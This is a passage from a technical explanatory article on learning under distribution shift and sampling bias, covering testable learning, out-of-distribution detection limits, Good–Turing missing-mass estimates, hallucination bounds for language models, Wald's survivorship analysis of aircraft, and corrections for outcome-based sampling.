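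With several inputs, the counterpart of a threshold is a halfspace, which classifies a case as positive if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cut-off. The counterpart of the gap is what Klivans and colleagues call the disagreement region, the set of inputs on which two functions from the class can differ even though both are close to the true function on the training distribution. Counting target inputs in this region works well when the boundary passes through the centre of the training data. When the boundary is far from the centre, nearly all training cases have the same label and give little information about the boundary's direction, so the method needs exponentially many training cases.

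Their other method compares moments, which are averages of products of inputs, such as age times temperature. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between the two samples, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and classifies by its sign. This works when the true function lies between two polynomials at every input and those polynomials are close together on the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is about the same in the target population. The two bounding polynomials are therefore close together there too, and the true function must also be close to the fitted one.

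With d inputs, the results for some standard classes are:

| True function | Distribution of training inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the centre | Log-concave (includes the normal) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace | Normal | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision tree of size s | Independent random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex set | Normal | At least 2^Ω(d) |
| Monotone function (never falls as an input rises) | Independent random bits | At least 2^Ω(d) |

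For convex sets and monotone functions, learning without a shift takes time exponential in only about the square root of d. Certifying a classifier under a shift can therefore be much harder than training it.

If no function in the class fits the outcomes exactly, the guarantee weakens to an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the smallest sum of training error and target error that any function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term like the one in λ.

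### Abstaining on individual cases

Rejecting the whole target sample is wasteful if the problem is confined to one kind of patient. Goldwasser and colleagues had already studied learners that abstain case by case. Such a learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. It must abstain on only a small share of training inputs and misclassify only a small share of target inputs. It can abstain on any number of target inputs, because sometimes it should abstain on nearly all of them.

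Goldwasser and colleagues show why a learner needs unlabelled target inputs to find inputs that the training data do not cover. Suppose that the positives form an interval and that every training case is negative. The interval could then lie between any two neighbouring training inputs. If the learner abstains in every gap that contains more than k target inputs and predicts "negative" everywhere else, it makes at most k errors, because all the positives are in one gap. Without the target inputs, it could not know where to abstain. Their real-life example is a model trained on lung scans from before 2019. A scan showing COVID-19 may look unremarkable on its own, but a cluster of similar new scans stands out.

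Their algorithm trains a classifier, then searches the same class of classifiers for another that agrees with it on the training inputs but differs on many target inputs. It abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more alternatives. This search is computationally hard even for simple classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) avoids it. The method uses polynomials to find regions where target inputs are much more common than training inputs, and abstains there. It is efficient for many classes, but assumes the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution.

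Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the training inputs may have any distribution, a learner that rejects whole samples can be converted efficiently into one that abstains on single cases. Each time the original learner rejects a sample, it has found a weak difference between training and target inputs, and the conversion combines many of these differences into a rule for when to abstain. Abstaining on single cases was already believed to be intractable for halfspaces, so rejecting whole samples must be as well. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target sample. For developers who can afford labelling, this is probably the most useful result of the group.

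Abstaining can also be unfair to some groups. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial gender classifiers that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of their training data. A version that abstained on those faces would make fewer errors but would still serve dark-skinned people worse than others. For such uses, they recommend collecting more diverse data, even if it costs more, or not using machine learning at all.

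### The extension to neural networks

The results so far concern yes-or-no outcomes. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend testable learning to networks that predict a number, such as a white cell count. Let L be the root mean squared error. If the learner accepts, then with high probability its network h satisfies

L_target(h) ≤ min L_train(f) + min [L_train(f′) + L_target(f′)] + ε

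where each minimum is over all networks in the class. The first term is the best achievable error on the training distribution, and the second is λ again.

The test builds a set of features from both samples and checks whether any combination of them varies much more, or much less, among target inputs than among training inputs. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (which turn a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1), the test runs in polynomial time. The training inputs must be bounded and meet a condition that stops rare inputs from dominating the averages. For a single ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative sums, the running time includes a factor of 2^O(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε roughly squares that factor. For deeper networks of ReLUs, the exponent also grows with the size of the first layer and roughly doubles with each added layer.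 The theorem therefore shows that the approach can work in principle for small networks, but it is far from certifying a large deployed model.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues make no assumption about the target inputs, but they need a limit on how extreme the target outcomes can be, and they prove that some such limit is necessary. Without one, a few enormous outcomes could raise the average squared error and be undetectable from the inputs.

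### When detection is impossible

Many deployed systems have to flag unfamiliar inputs one at a time, without a target sample beforehand, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The detector learns only from normal cases but receives both normal and novel cases in use. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the task learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every pair of normal and novel distributions under consideration, meaning that its error approaches the lowest its class of detectors allows as the training set grows.

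Detection fails if normal and novel cases can produce some of the same inputs and the developer knows nothing more. Suppose both kinds of case are equally likely to produce a certain input. The detector should let that input through if 1% of deployed cases are novel, but flag it if 60% are. The training data are the same either way, so no algorithm can be right in both situations. Fang and colleagues prove that, if any pair of distributions is possible, detection is also not learnable when the detector is judged only by how well it ranks normal cases above novel ones, even though that score does not depend on the share of novel cases.

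Detection can fail even when normal and novel cases have disjoint supports. For example, normal cases might take a million different values scattered between 0 and 1, and novel cases another million values scattered among them. After 1,000 training cases, almost every later input has a value that was not in the training data, and its position does not indicate whether it is normal or novel.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail with disjoint supports when the class of detectors has limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that it can also fail with no limit on the class, even if the learner can decide during collection how many examples to use. They also showed that if a share α of deployed cases is novel, no rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). If 10% of cases are novel,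 this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

Garov and Chaudhuri then list what a developer could add to disjoint supports to make detection learnable:

| Additional knowledge | Learnable? | Can the developer fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| A known minimum gap between normal and novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs span at most a known width |
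| A known limit on how abruptly the density of normal (or of novel) inputs changes | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs span at most a known width |
| The support of the normal inputs is convex | Only with a single input | Only with a single input |
| The support is convex and the normal inputs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more inputs, even if the width is known |

If the minimum distance between training cases and novel inputs is known, one can accept any input closer than that to a training case and flag the rest. This is the nearest-case check with a threshold based on knowledge of the problem instead of a percentile. The selection rule can sometimes supply that knowledge. For example, if a study enrolled only people under 65 and the only novel patients are over 70, the gap in age is at least five years. The number of training cases required still grows exponentially with the number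 of input variables. If ten cases are enough to cover the range of one variable, six variables require about a million.

Fang and colleagues find that detection is also learnable when there are only finitely many possible inputs and the class of detectors is rich enough to represent almost any division of them. If there are only finitely many distributions of normal cases to consider, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single detector that is close to the best in its class both on the normal cases and on every kind of novel case that might accompany them. They conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

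Practical detectors often have a further limitation because they reduce each input to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a proof by Zhang and colleagues (2021) that if many different inputs share a score, some other distribution of inputs will produce the same scores as the training data. For example, if the score is the distance from an average temperature of 37 °C, a ward of patients at 35 °C gets the same scores as a ward at 39 °C.

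*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, without labels or further assumptions, a detector that adapts to inputs while in use cannot keep both its full power to detect novel inputs and a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

### Well-covered inputs with distorted outcomes

The methods in this section compare only inputs, so they cannot detect a region that has plenty of data but unrepresentative recorded outcomes. Suppose staff record 10% of cases at every value of x. Below x = 0.5, all cases are negative. Above 0.5, where 35% of the target population lies, 70% of cases are positive, but the 10% that staff record are all positive.

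The training inputs then have the same distribution as the target inputs. A classifier cannot distinguish the two samples, the selection probability P(S=1 | x) is 10% for every x, and every new case has close neighbours in the training set. A threshold at 0.5 fits all the records perfectly, including held-out ones, and every model in an ensemble would learn it. A testable learner must also accept, because of its completeness guarantee. Yet the model misclassifies 30% of the cases above 0.5, which is 10.5% of the target population.

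This does not contradict the guarantees for testable learning, because λ is also 10.5% in this example. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows how to obtain a classifier h with a tighter guarantee than before:

target error of h ≤ λ + discrepancy + ε

For each function in the class, take the rate at which it disagrees with h on target inputs and subtract the rate at which it disagrees with h on training inputs. The discrepancy is the largest of these differences. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, and here it is zero. Stavropoulos notes that a developer generally cannot estimate λ without target outcomes. To discover the error, the developer would have to collect some outcomes that the staff did not choose, or learn that the staff record only positive cases above 0.5.

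## Estimating how much the sample has missed

Comparing training inputs with target inputs requires a target sample, which many developers don't have. They can still estimate how much of the population their data have missed, but not which parts. The estimate requires only a count of how often each kind of case occurs in the data.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, each with one diagnosis code, and 1,200 of the codes appear exactly once. The chance that the next patient has a code not yet in the records is then about 1,200 / 10,000, or 12%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s.

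### Why codes seen once measure the gap

Each diagnosis code is a type, and a type that occurs exactly once in the sample is a singleton. The missing mass M is the total probability of all types absent from the sample.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate by leaving out one record at a time and checking whether its code occurs among the other 9,999. The code will be new only if it was a singleton. Repeating this for every record gives 1,200 new codes in 10,000 trials. Each trial imitates the arrival of a new patient at a hospital with 9,999 records, so the share of trials with a new code estimates the chance that the next patient's code will be new.

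In symbols, let p(u) be the probability of type u, n the number of records and f₁ the number of singletons. A type is a singleton with probability n p(u) (1 − p(u))^(n−1), and it is absent with probability (1 − p(u))^n. Therefore

E[f₁ / n] = Σ p(u) (1 − p(u))^(n−1)

E[M] = Σ p(u) (1 − p(u))^n

The exponents differ by one because each trial uses a file that is one record short. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points here. The derivation requires no assumptions about how many types exist or how common each one is.

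The estimate depends on what the developer counts as a type. If the hospital grouped its codes into 20 broad classes, there would probably be no singletons and the estimate would be zero. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* extends the method to measurements such as temperature, where exact repeats mean little. The developer counts the records that are farther than a chosen distance from every other record. Their share of the sample estimates the chance that the next case will be that far from every record in the sample.

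### How accurate the estimate is

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, combine earlier results into a simple guarantee. If the n draws are independent and come from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|M − f₁/n| ≤ 3 √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 6.3 percentage points, so the missing mass lies between 5.7% and 18.3%.

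The typical error is much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n the mean squared error is close to

(1/n) × E[2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 500 of the hospital's codes appear twice, the typical error is about 0.45 points. For the least favourable distribution it would be about 0.79 points, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee less than about 0.5.

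An error of half a percentage point is small when the missing mass is 12%, but it is fifty times the missing mass when that is 0.01%. Suppose each type is half as common as the one before it. A sample of any large size then contains about 1.4 singletons on average, and about one sample in five contains none. In those samples the Good–Turing estimate is zero, although the true missing mass is not. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution. They note that Good–Turing does achieve a small relative error when the distribution has a long tail of rare types that roughly follows a power law. An estimate near zero is therefore not proof that nothing is missing.

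### Overlap between data sources

A similar count works when several sources describe the same population. Suppose five people each list 40 films. Together they name 100 different films, 50 of which appear on only one list. Those 50 singletons are a quarter of the 200 mentions, so the next mention has about a 25% chance of being a new film. The films already listed cover the other 75% of mentions.

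Overlap can also indicate how many films are missing. If every film were equally likely to be listed, there would be about 100 / 0.75 = 133 films in all. But famous films take up more than their share of the mentions, so the total is probably higher. A method called Chao92 corrects for this:

total = c / C + f₁ γ² / C

Here c is the number of different films, C is the coverage (0.75) and γ² measures how much the films' chances of being listed vary. If 20 films are on two lists, 15 on three, 10 on four and 5 on all five, γ² is about 0.17 and the estimated total is about 145, so about 45 films are missing.

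Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, used this method to correct training sets without any target inputs, and believed they were the first to do so. They divided the data into ranges of the input most correlated with the outcome and estimated how many cases were missing from each range. Where many were missing, they either gave the existing cases more weight or added synthetic ones.

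Adding synthetic cases helped in some tests more than others. In a simulation where most records of car fuel consumption came from just one of three cities, synthetic cases drawn from a smoothed version of the data greatly reduced the error, while reweighting did worst of all the methods. In another test, nearly all the training images showed either black dogs or cats of other colours. Reweighting helped little because there were almost no black cats to give weight to, and synthetic images helped more. In tests on real data that Chung and colleagues paid online workers to collect, synthetic cases improved predictions of a film's revenue from its budget but made little difference to a model relating the height and weight of basketball players.

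The method assumes that the sources are independent. If all the workers copied from the same list of famous players, their answers would overlap heavily and the estimated number of missing players would fall, even though the workers had found fewer players. Chung and colleagues expected individual workers to favour popular items, and a preference that all workers share also lowers the estimate, but by less.

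### Facts seen once and false statements by language models

A model can be right about unseen cases where outcomes follow a pattern, so the missing mass is not an error rate. But some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala used this to link singletons to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce.

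In their setting, each training document contains at most one fact, every fact is true, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed source. A model is calibrated if, among all the statements it generates with a given probability, the average probability in the source is the same. If 20% of the training facts are singletons, then about 20% of the source's probability belongs to facts that are absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to give statements outside its training data about the same total probability. Most such statements are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. With probability at least 1 − δ,

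hallucination rate ≥ f₁/n − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

where false statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to one. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no more than f₁/n. They add that the argument doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, since most real titles appear many times in a large training set.

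Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements.

For birthdays, the 2024 bound is too weak to be useful. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at 99% confidence the third term alone subtracts about 82 percentage points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a better bound that also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". They count as singletons the questions that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know". With 20% singletons, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration,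 their bound gives an error rate of at least 18%.

This bound applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements. Such a model is not calibrated, because abstentions are more common in its output than in the training text. They argue that later training fails to teach abstention partly because most benchmarks give no credit for it, so a guess always has a better expected score.

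The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on this point. Each of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This method reduced both errors and accuracy, so it would score worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions specified the credit for abstaining, the method scored higher than the unmodified models at every level of credit.

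Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model cannot avoid false statements by giving up calibration alone. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, some of that probability almost certainly goes to false ones. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model still generates unseen statements. Their experiment offers only modest support, because it used simple word-sequence models of customer reviews, and the judges assessed only whether each output could be a review.

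These proofs assume that all unseen statements are equally, or nearly equally, likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that under this assumption a model could make almost no discoveries, which are true statements absent from the training data. They propose that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to false statements among these candidates then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, if every candidate has a 10% chance of being true, a model would be expected to produce nine false statements for each discovery.

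Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models on sets of chemical formulas in which they varied the share of singletons, combinations of elements that occurred only once, from 0 to 100%. The models correctly proposed materials that entered a public database after the training data ended more often when the training set contained more singletons. This also held when every training set contained the same number of different combinations. When one of the models was trained for three or five passes through the data instead of one, its calibration worsened as the share of singletons rose, and the trend toward more correct proposals disappeared.

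The objection is convincing for chemistry, where known materials indicate which others might exist, but not for strangers' birthdays. The researchers chose the share of singletons in the data for the experiments, so f₁/n no longer estimates how much of the original source is missing. The experiments therefore show more about training than about estimation.

### When a filter removes a whole category

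The Good–Turing estimate requires future cases to come from the same distribution as past ones. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 records divide as follows, with no code shared between the two rows:

| Category | Records | Codes seen once |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 2,000 | 300 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 900 |

Now suppose a script deletes every injury record before the developer sees the file. The developer counts 900 singletons in the remaining 8,000 records and estimates that 11.3% of future patients will have a new code. But the fifth of patients who have injuries will all have new codes, as will about 11.3% of the rest. The true figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.113, or 29%.

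Deleting a fifth of the data more than doubled the gap, yet the estimate fell slightly from 12%. Its guaranteed 95% interval, 4.2% to 18.3%, excludes the true value. With more records from the same script, the estimate would approach zero, but the true figure would never fall below 20%. Singletons show that the sample is too small to include every type that can enter it. A type with a selection probability of zero never becomes a singleton, whether a script deleted it or, in a text corpus, people never wrote it down.

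Other processing can distort the count without removing a category. If the developer keeps only one record per code, every code becomes a singleton and the estimate rises to 100%. If the hospital files each patient at both admission and discharge, every code appears at least twice and the estimate falls to zero. A script that drops rare codes also reduces the estimate to zero. Developers should count singletons before removing duplicates or rare types, and count each patient once.

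A developer who has the script's log can easily calculate the 29%, because the log shows that the script deleted 2,000 of 10,000 records, all of them for injuries. The 8,000 remaining records aren't enough to calculate it, since they would look the same if the hospital had never treated an injury.

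## Inferring unseen cases from a known selection rule

In the hospital example, the script's log supplied the number of missing records and their category. Often a developer knows less about the missing cases but knows how a case's outcome affects its chance of entering the data. The absence of a case is then evidence about its outcome. For example, if a committee approves most good proposals and few bad ones, a rejection suggests that the proposal was bad. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, used this kind of reasoning in the Second World War to estimate what had happened to aircraft that nobody could inspect.

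### Planes that did not return

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) begins with a mission of 400 planes, of which 380 return. Of the returning planes, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The damage to the 20 lost planes is unknown.

Wald assumes that only enemy hits bring planes down and that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. A plane that takes j hits therefore returns with probability q^j, which is its selection probability. He also ignores sampling error, which implies that no plane was due to take more than five hits, since otherwise some would have returned with six or more.

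A plane that falls at the first hit might have taken three if it had kept flying. Wald therefore imagines that the enemy fires dummy bullets, which hit the planes but do no damage. Let B_j be the number of planes that would take j dummy hits, and A_j the number that actually returned with j hits. Then A_j = q^j B_j, or B_j = A_j / q^j. Since the B_j must add up to the number of planes sent, N,

A₀ + A₁/q + A₂/q² + … + A₅/q⁵ = N

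In the example, 80 of the 400 planes did not return unhit, so

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The left-hand side falls as q rises, so only one value of q can satisfy the equation. The left-hand side is about 90 at q = 0.8, which is too high, and about 72 at q = 0.9, which is too low. The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit has a 14.9% chance of bringing a plane down.

This value also gives the likely history of the lost planes:

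| Hits | Returned | Would have taken this many dummy hits | Lost from that group | Brought down by this hit (first, second, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The calculation for the last column starts with the 80 planes that took at least one hit. The first hit brought down 14.9% of them, or about 12 of the 20 planes lost. Of the 68 that survived it, 32 returned without another hit, so 36 took a second. That hit brought down 14.9% of the 36, or 5.4, and the same calculation repeats for each later hit. In total the planes took about 134 hits, 20 of them fatal, but the returning planes show only 102 hits, none of them fatal.

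The survival chance per hit does not depend on how often the enemy hits. In another of Wald's examples, only 30% of the planes return without a hit, instead of 80%, but the chance is almost the same, at 0.87.

Real missions are small enough for sampling error to matter. For a mission of 500 planes with 25 losses and a similar pattern of hits, Wald estimates q at 0.850, with a 95% interval from 0.801 to 0.912. The corresponding interval for the chance that a hit is fatal is about 9% to 20%.

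### When later hits may be more dangerous

A damaged plane may be easier to bring down than an undamaged one. Wald therefore relaxes the assumption of equal survival and requires only that the chance of surviving a hit never rises from one hit to the next. His equation still holds, with q^j replaced by the product of the survival chances for the first j hits, but it is now one equation with five unknowns. Many solutions fit the data, so Wald looks for the lowest survival chance that any of them allows:

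| Hits taken | Chance of surviving them all if every hit is equally dangerous | Lowest chance if later hits may be more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 52% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% |

The last row is the easiest to check. Suppose the first four hits are harmless and the fifth is nearly always fatal. Then all 20 lost planes must have taken five hits. Two planes returned with five hits, so 2 of 22 survived, or 9%. The equal-survival figure for five hits, 45%, is also the highest consistent with the data. The same 400 planes give a single figure if we assume equal survival and a range from 9% to 45% if we don't, and data from the returning planes can't confirm that assumption.

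Partial knowledge of the selection rule narrows the range of possible estimates. In an example with slightly different data, Wald assumes that the chance of surviving each hit is between 80% and 90% of the chance of surviving the previous hit. The chance of surviving three hits is then between 43% and 48%, and the chance of surviving five is between 9% and 15%.

### Which parts of the plane were vulnerable

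Wald also applies the method to parts of a plane. In this example, 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them, and the equation gives an average survival chance of 0.85 per hit. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's surface. If hits land evenly and engine hits are no more dangerous than others, about 54 of the 202 hits should be on the engines. The returning planes have only 39 there. In general,

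survival chance for a part = average survival chance × (share of hits on returning planes) / (share of all hits)

For the engines, this gives a plane's chance of surviving a hit as 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 = 0.61. The fuselage has the most hits on the returning planes, 78, but it is also the largest part, with 34.6% of the surface. A plane's chance of surviving a hit there is 0.95, so such a hit is much less dangerous than one on an engine.

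The calculation requires the share of all hits that land on each part, including hits on the lost planes. Wald proposes estimating these shares from the spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. He shows that the returning planes are not enough to determine them, because if all their hits are in one area, either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. An analyst who doesn't know the shares can find a lower bound on the chance that a plane survives a hit to a given part by assuming that hits to that part brought down every lost plane.

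In the popular story, the American military wants to add armour where returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald persuades it to protect the engines instead. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds "very little evidence for the best bits". Wald's memoranda are highly technical and do not tell the military what to do. W. Allen Wallis, who worked in Wald's research group, mentioned aircraft vulnerability only twice in his memoir of the group and did not name Wald in connection with it. Casselman later added a postscript about a note in which Wallis does credit Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes the note, which Wallis wrote in 1980, 35 years after the war. He recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. The note supports the story's account of the military's mistake and Wald's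 reasoning, but not the dramatic meeting or any change to the armour.

### Keeping every positive and few negatives

Developers sometimes deliberately select training examples based on their outcomes. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (Sklar, 2022) describes a product from the location-data company Foursquare that estimates whether advertisements bring people into shops. To do this, it needs the probability that a given person would visit a shop on a given day without seeing the advertisement. Days without a visit outnumber days with one by several orders of magnitude, so discarding most of the days without a visit greatly reduces computation and loses little information.

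Suppose a developer keeps every positive case and a random 1% of the negatives. Let p be the true probability of a positive for cases with inputs x, and p* the probability among the cases kept. Positives enter the sample in proportion to p and negatives in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − p), so

p* / (1 − p*) = 100 × p / (1 − p)

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of a positive. The sample multiplies the odds by 100, so the developer has to divide them by 100 again. On a logarithmic scale this is a subtraction:

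log-odds in the population = log-odds in the sample − ln 100

A predicted probability of 50% means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 1/100, giving a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. A prediction of 90% becomes 8.3%, and one of 99% becomes 49.7%. Developers need the correction if they multiply the predictions by a cost or compare them with a fixed threshold, but not if they only rank cases, because it does not change the order of the predictions.

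For other rules, the developer replaces 100 by the ratio of the two selection probabilities, s(x, 1) / s(x, 0), where s(x, y) = P(S=1 | x, y). Sklar gives a version for any number of outcomes:

P(y | x, S=1) = p(y | x) s(x, y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) s(x, y′)

The developer fits p(y | x) so that the left-hand side matches the sampled data. For logistic regression with a constant ratio, this gives the same result as fitting the model in the usual way and subtracting the logarithm of the ratio from the intercept. If the ratio varies with x, including the rule in the fitting is better, because the model may be unable to represent the log-odds in the sample even when it can represent those in the population.

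A developer who does not know the sampling rates may still know how common positives are in the population. If selection depends only on the outcome, this is enough to calculate the ratio of the sampling rate for positives to the rate for negatives, which equals the odds of a positive in the sample divided by the odds in the population. If half the sample is positive, compared with 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 / (1/99) = 99.

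Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction*, use a known prevalence to train neural networks on medical images. Suppose the people who assemble a dataset decide in advance how many malignant and benign cases to include. The labels alone then reveal nothing about how common cancer is. What the data do show is which images go with each label, and by Bayes' rule

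p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The training method therefore rewards a high p(y | x) / p(y) instead of a high p(y | x) alone, where p(y) is the average probability that the network would give to the label over the whole population.

Le Folgoc and colleagues compared this method with importance weighting, which gives each training case more or less influence so that the sample resembles the population. They used both methods to classify lung nodules as malignant or benign. When they assumed that 30% of nodules were malignant, close to the share in the data, the two methods performed about equally well. When they assumed 0.1%, two types of network trained with importance weighting both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on malignant and on benign nodules) of 50%, no better than guessing. With the corrected training, the two types reached 66% and 81%.

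Balanced accuracy alone isn't a fair test, because if only one nodule in a thousand is malignant, calling them all benign is right 99.9% of the time. But the weighted networks also became much worse at ranking malignant nodules above benign ones. A likely reason is that the weights made each malignant case count about a thousandth as much as a benign one, so the networks learned little from the malignant cases.

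### One term for seen cases and one for unseen cases

Sklar's formula takes it as given that a case entered the data, so it ignores the cases that did not. If the developer has the inputs of the unseen cases, they can contribute too. The likelihood is the probability that a model, together with the selection rule, gives to everything the developer knows:

likelihood = ∏_seen p(y_i | x_i) s(x_i, y_i) × ∏_unseen Σ_y p(y | x_k) (1 − s(x_k, y))

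Each seen case contributes the probability of its outcome times the probability that a case with that outcome would enter the training data. Each unseen case contributes the probability of being left out, averaged over the outcomes it might have had. The developer chooses the model that maximizes the product of these contributions, or combines that product with a prior.

If selection depends only on x, every unseen term reduces to 1 − s(x_k), which is the same for every outcome model, so the unseen cases don't affect the choice of model. This is the missing-at-random case. If selection also depends on y, the unseen terms differ between models, so the unseen cases provide evidence about which model is correct.

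When the inputs of the unseen cases are also missing, as with Wald's planes, the average runs over x too. If b_j is the share of planes due to take j hits, a plane that returns with j hits contributes b_j q^j and a lost plane contributes 1 − Σ_j b_j q^j. Maximising the product of these terms recovers Wald's equation.

### Rejected proposals

The evidence from absences can be very strong. Suppose a company approves profitable proposals with probability 0.8 and loss-making ones with probability 0.1, and learns what a project earns only if it approves it. The company has rejected all five proposals of one kind, such as opening a shop at an airport. Assume that projects of this kind are either all profitable or all loss-making. The probability of five rejections is then

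- 0.2^5 = 0.00032 if they are profitable
- 0.9^5 = 0.59 if they are loss-making

The second figure is about 1,800 times the first. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities were equally likely should now be 99.95% sure that such projects lose money, although the company has never tried one.

This depends on whether the rejections were independent and on how often the committee approves profitable proposals. If the committee considered one proposal and then rejected the other four by citing that decision, the five rejections count as only one piece of evidence, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If the committee approves profitable proposals with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, five independent rejections favour "loss-making" by only about 8 to 1.

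The assumption that the projects succeed or fail together matters just as much. Suppose instead that only a share r of airport shops would be profitable. The chance of five rejections is then (0.9 − 0.7r)^5, which is about 12 times as high if none would be profitable as if half would. Someone who began by thinking every value of r equally likely would now expect about 18% of such shops to be profitable.

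### Knowing how many cases could have entered

The company must also know that there were five proposals. If it keeps files only on approved projects, those files will contain no airport shops, whether it rejected five proposals or never received one. The ratio in favour of "loss-making" is 4.5^n for n independent rejections, which is about 1,800 for n = 5. If there were no proposals, the ratio is 1, so the absence of airport shops is no evidence about their profits.

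Wald's method has the same requirement. If he had known the damage to the 380 returning planes but not how many had taken off, the data would have fit equally well with a mission of 380 planes and no losses (q = 1) or a mission of about 438 planes with q = 0.7. He could solve for q only because the military knew it had sent 400 planes.

Slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, define censoring as the case where some samples are unseen but their number is known, and truncation as the case where the number is unknown too. If the data are truncated, the developer has to drop the product over unseen cases from the likelihood and divide each seen term by the overall probability that a case enters the dataset. This can still work if the developer knows enough about the shape of the distribution. For example, if heights follow a normal curve and a dataset includes only people over 180 cm, the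 way the numbers fall above 180 cm indicates where the curve is centred. But that inference relies on the normal curve holding below 180 cm, where there are no data to check it.

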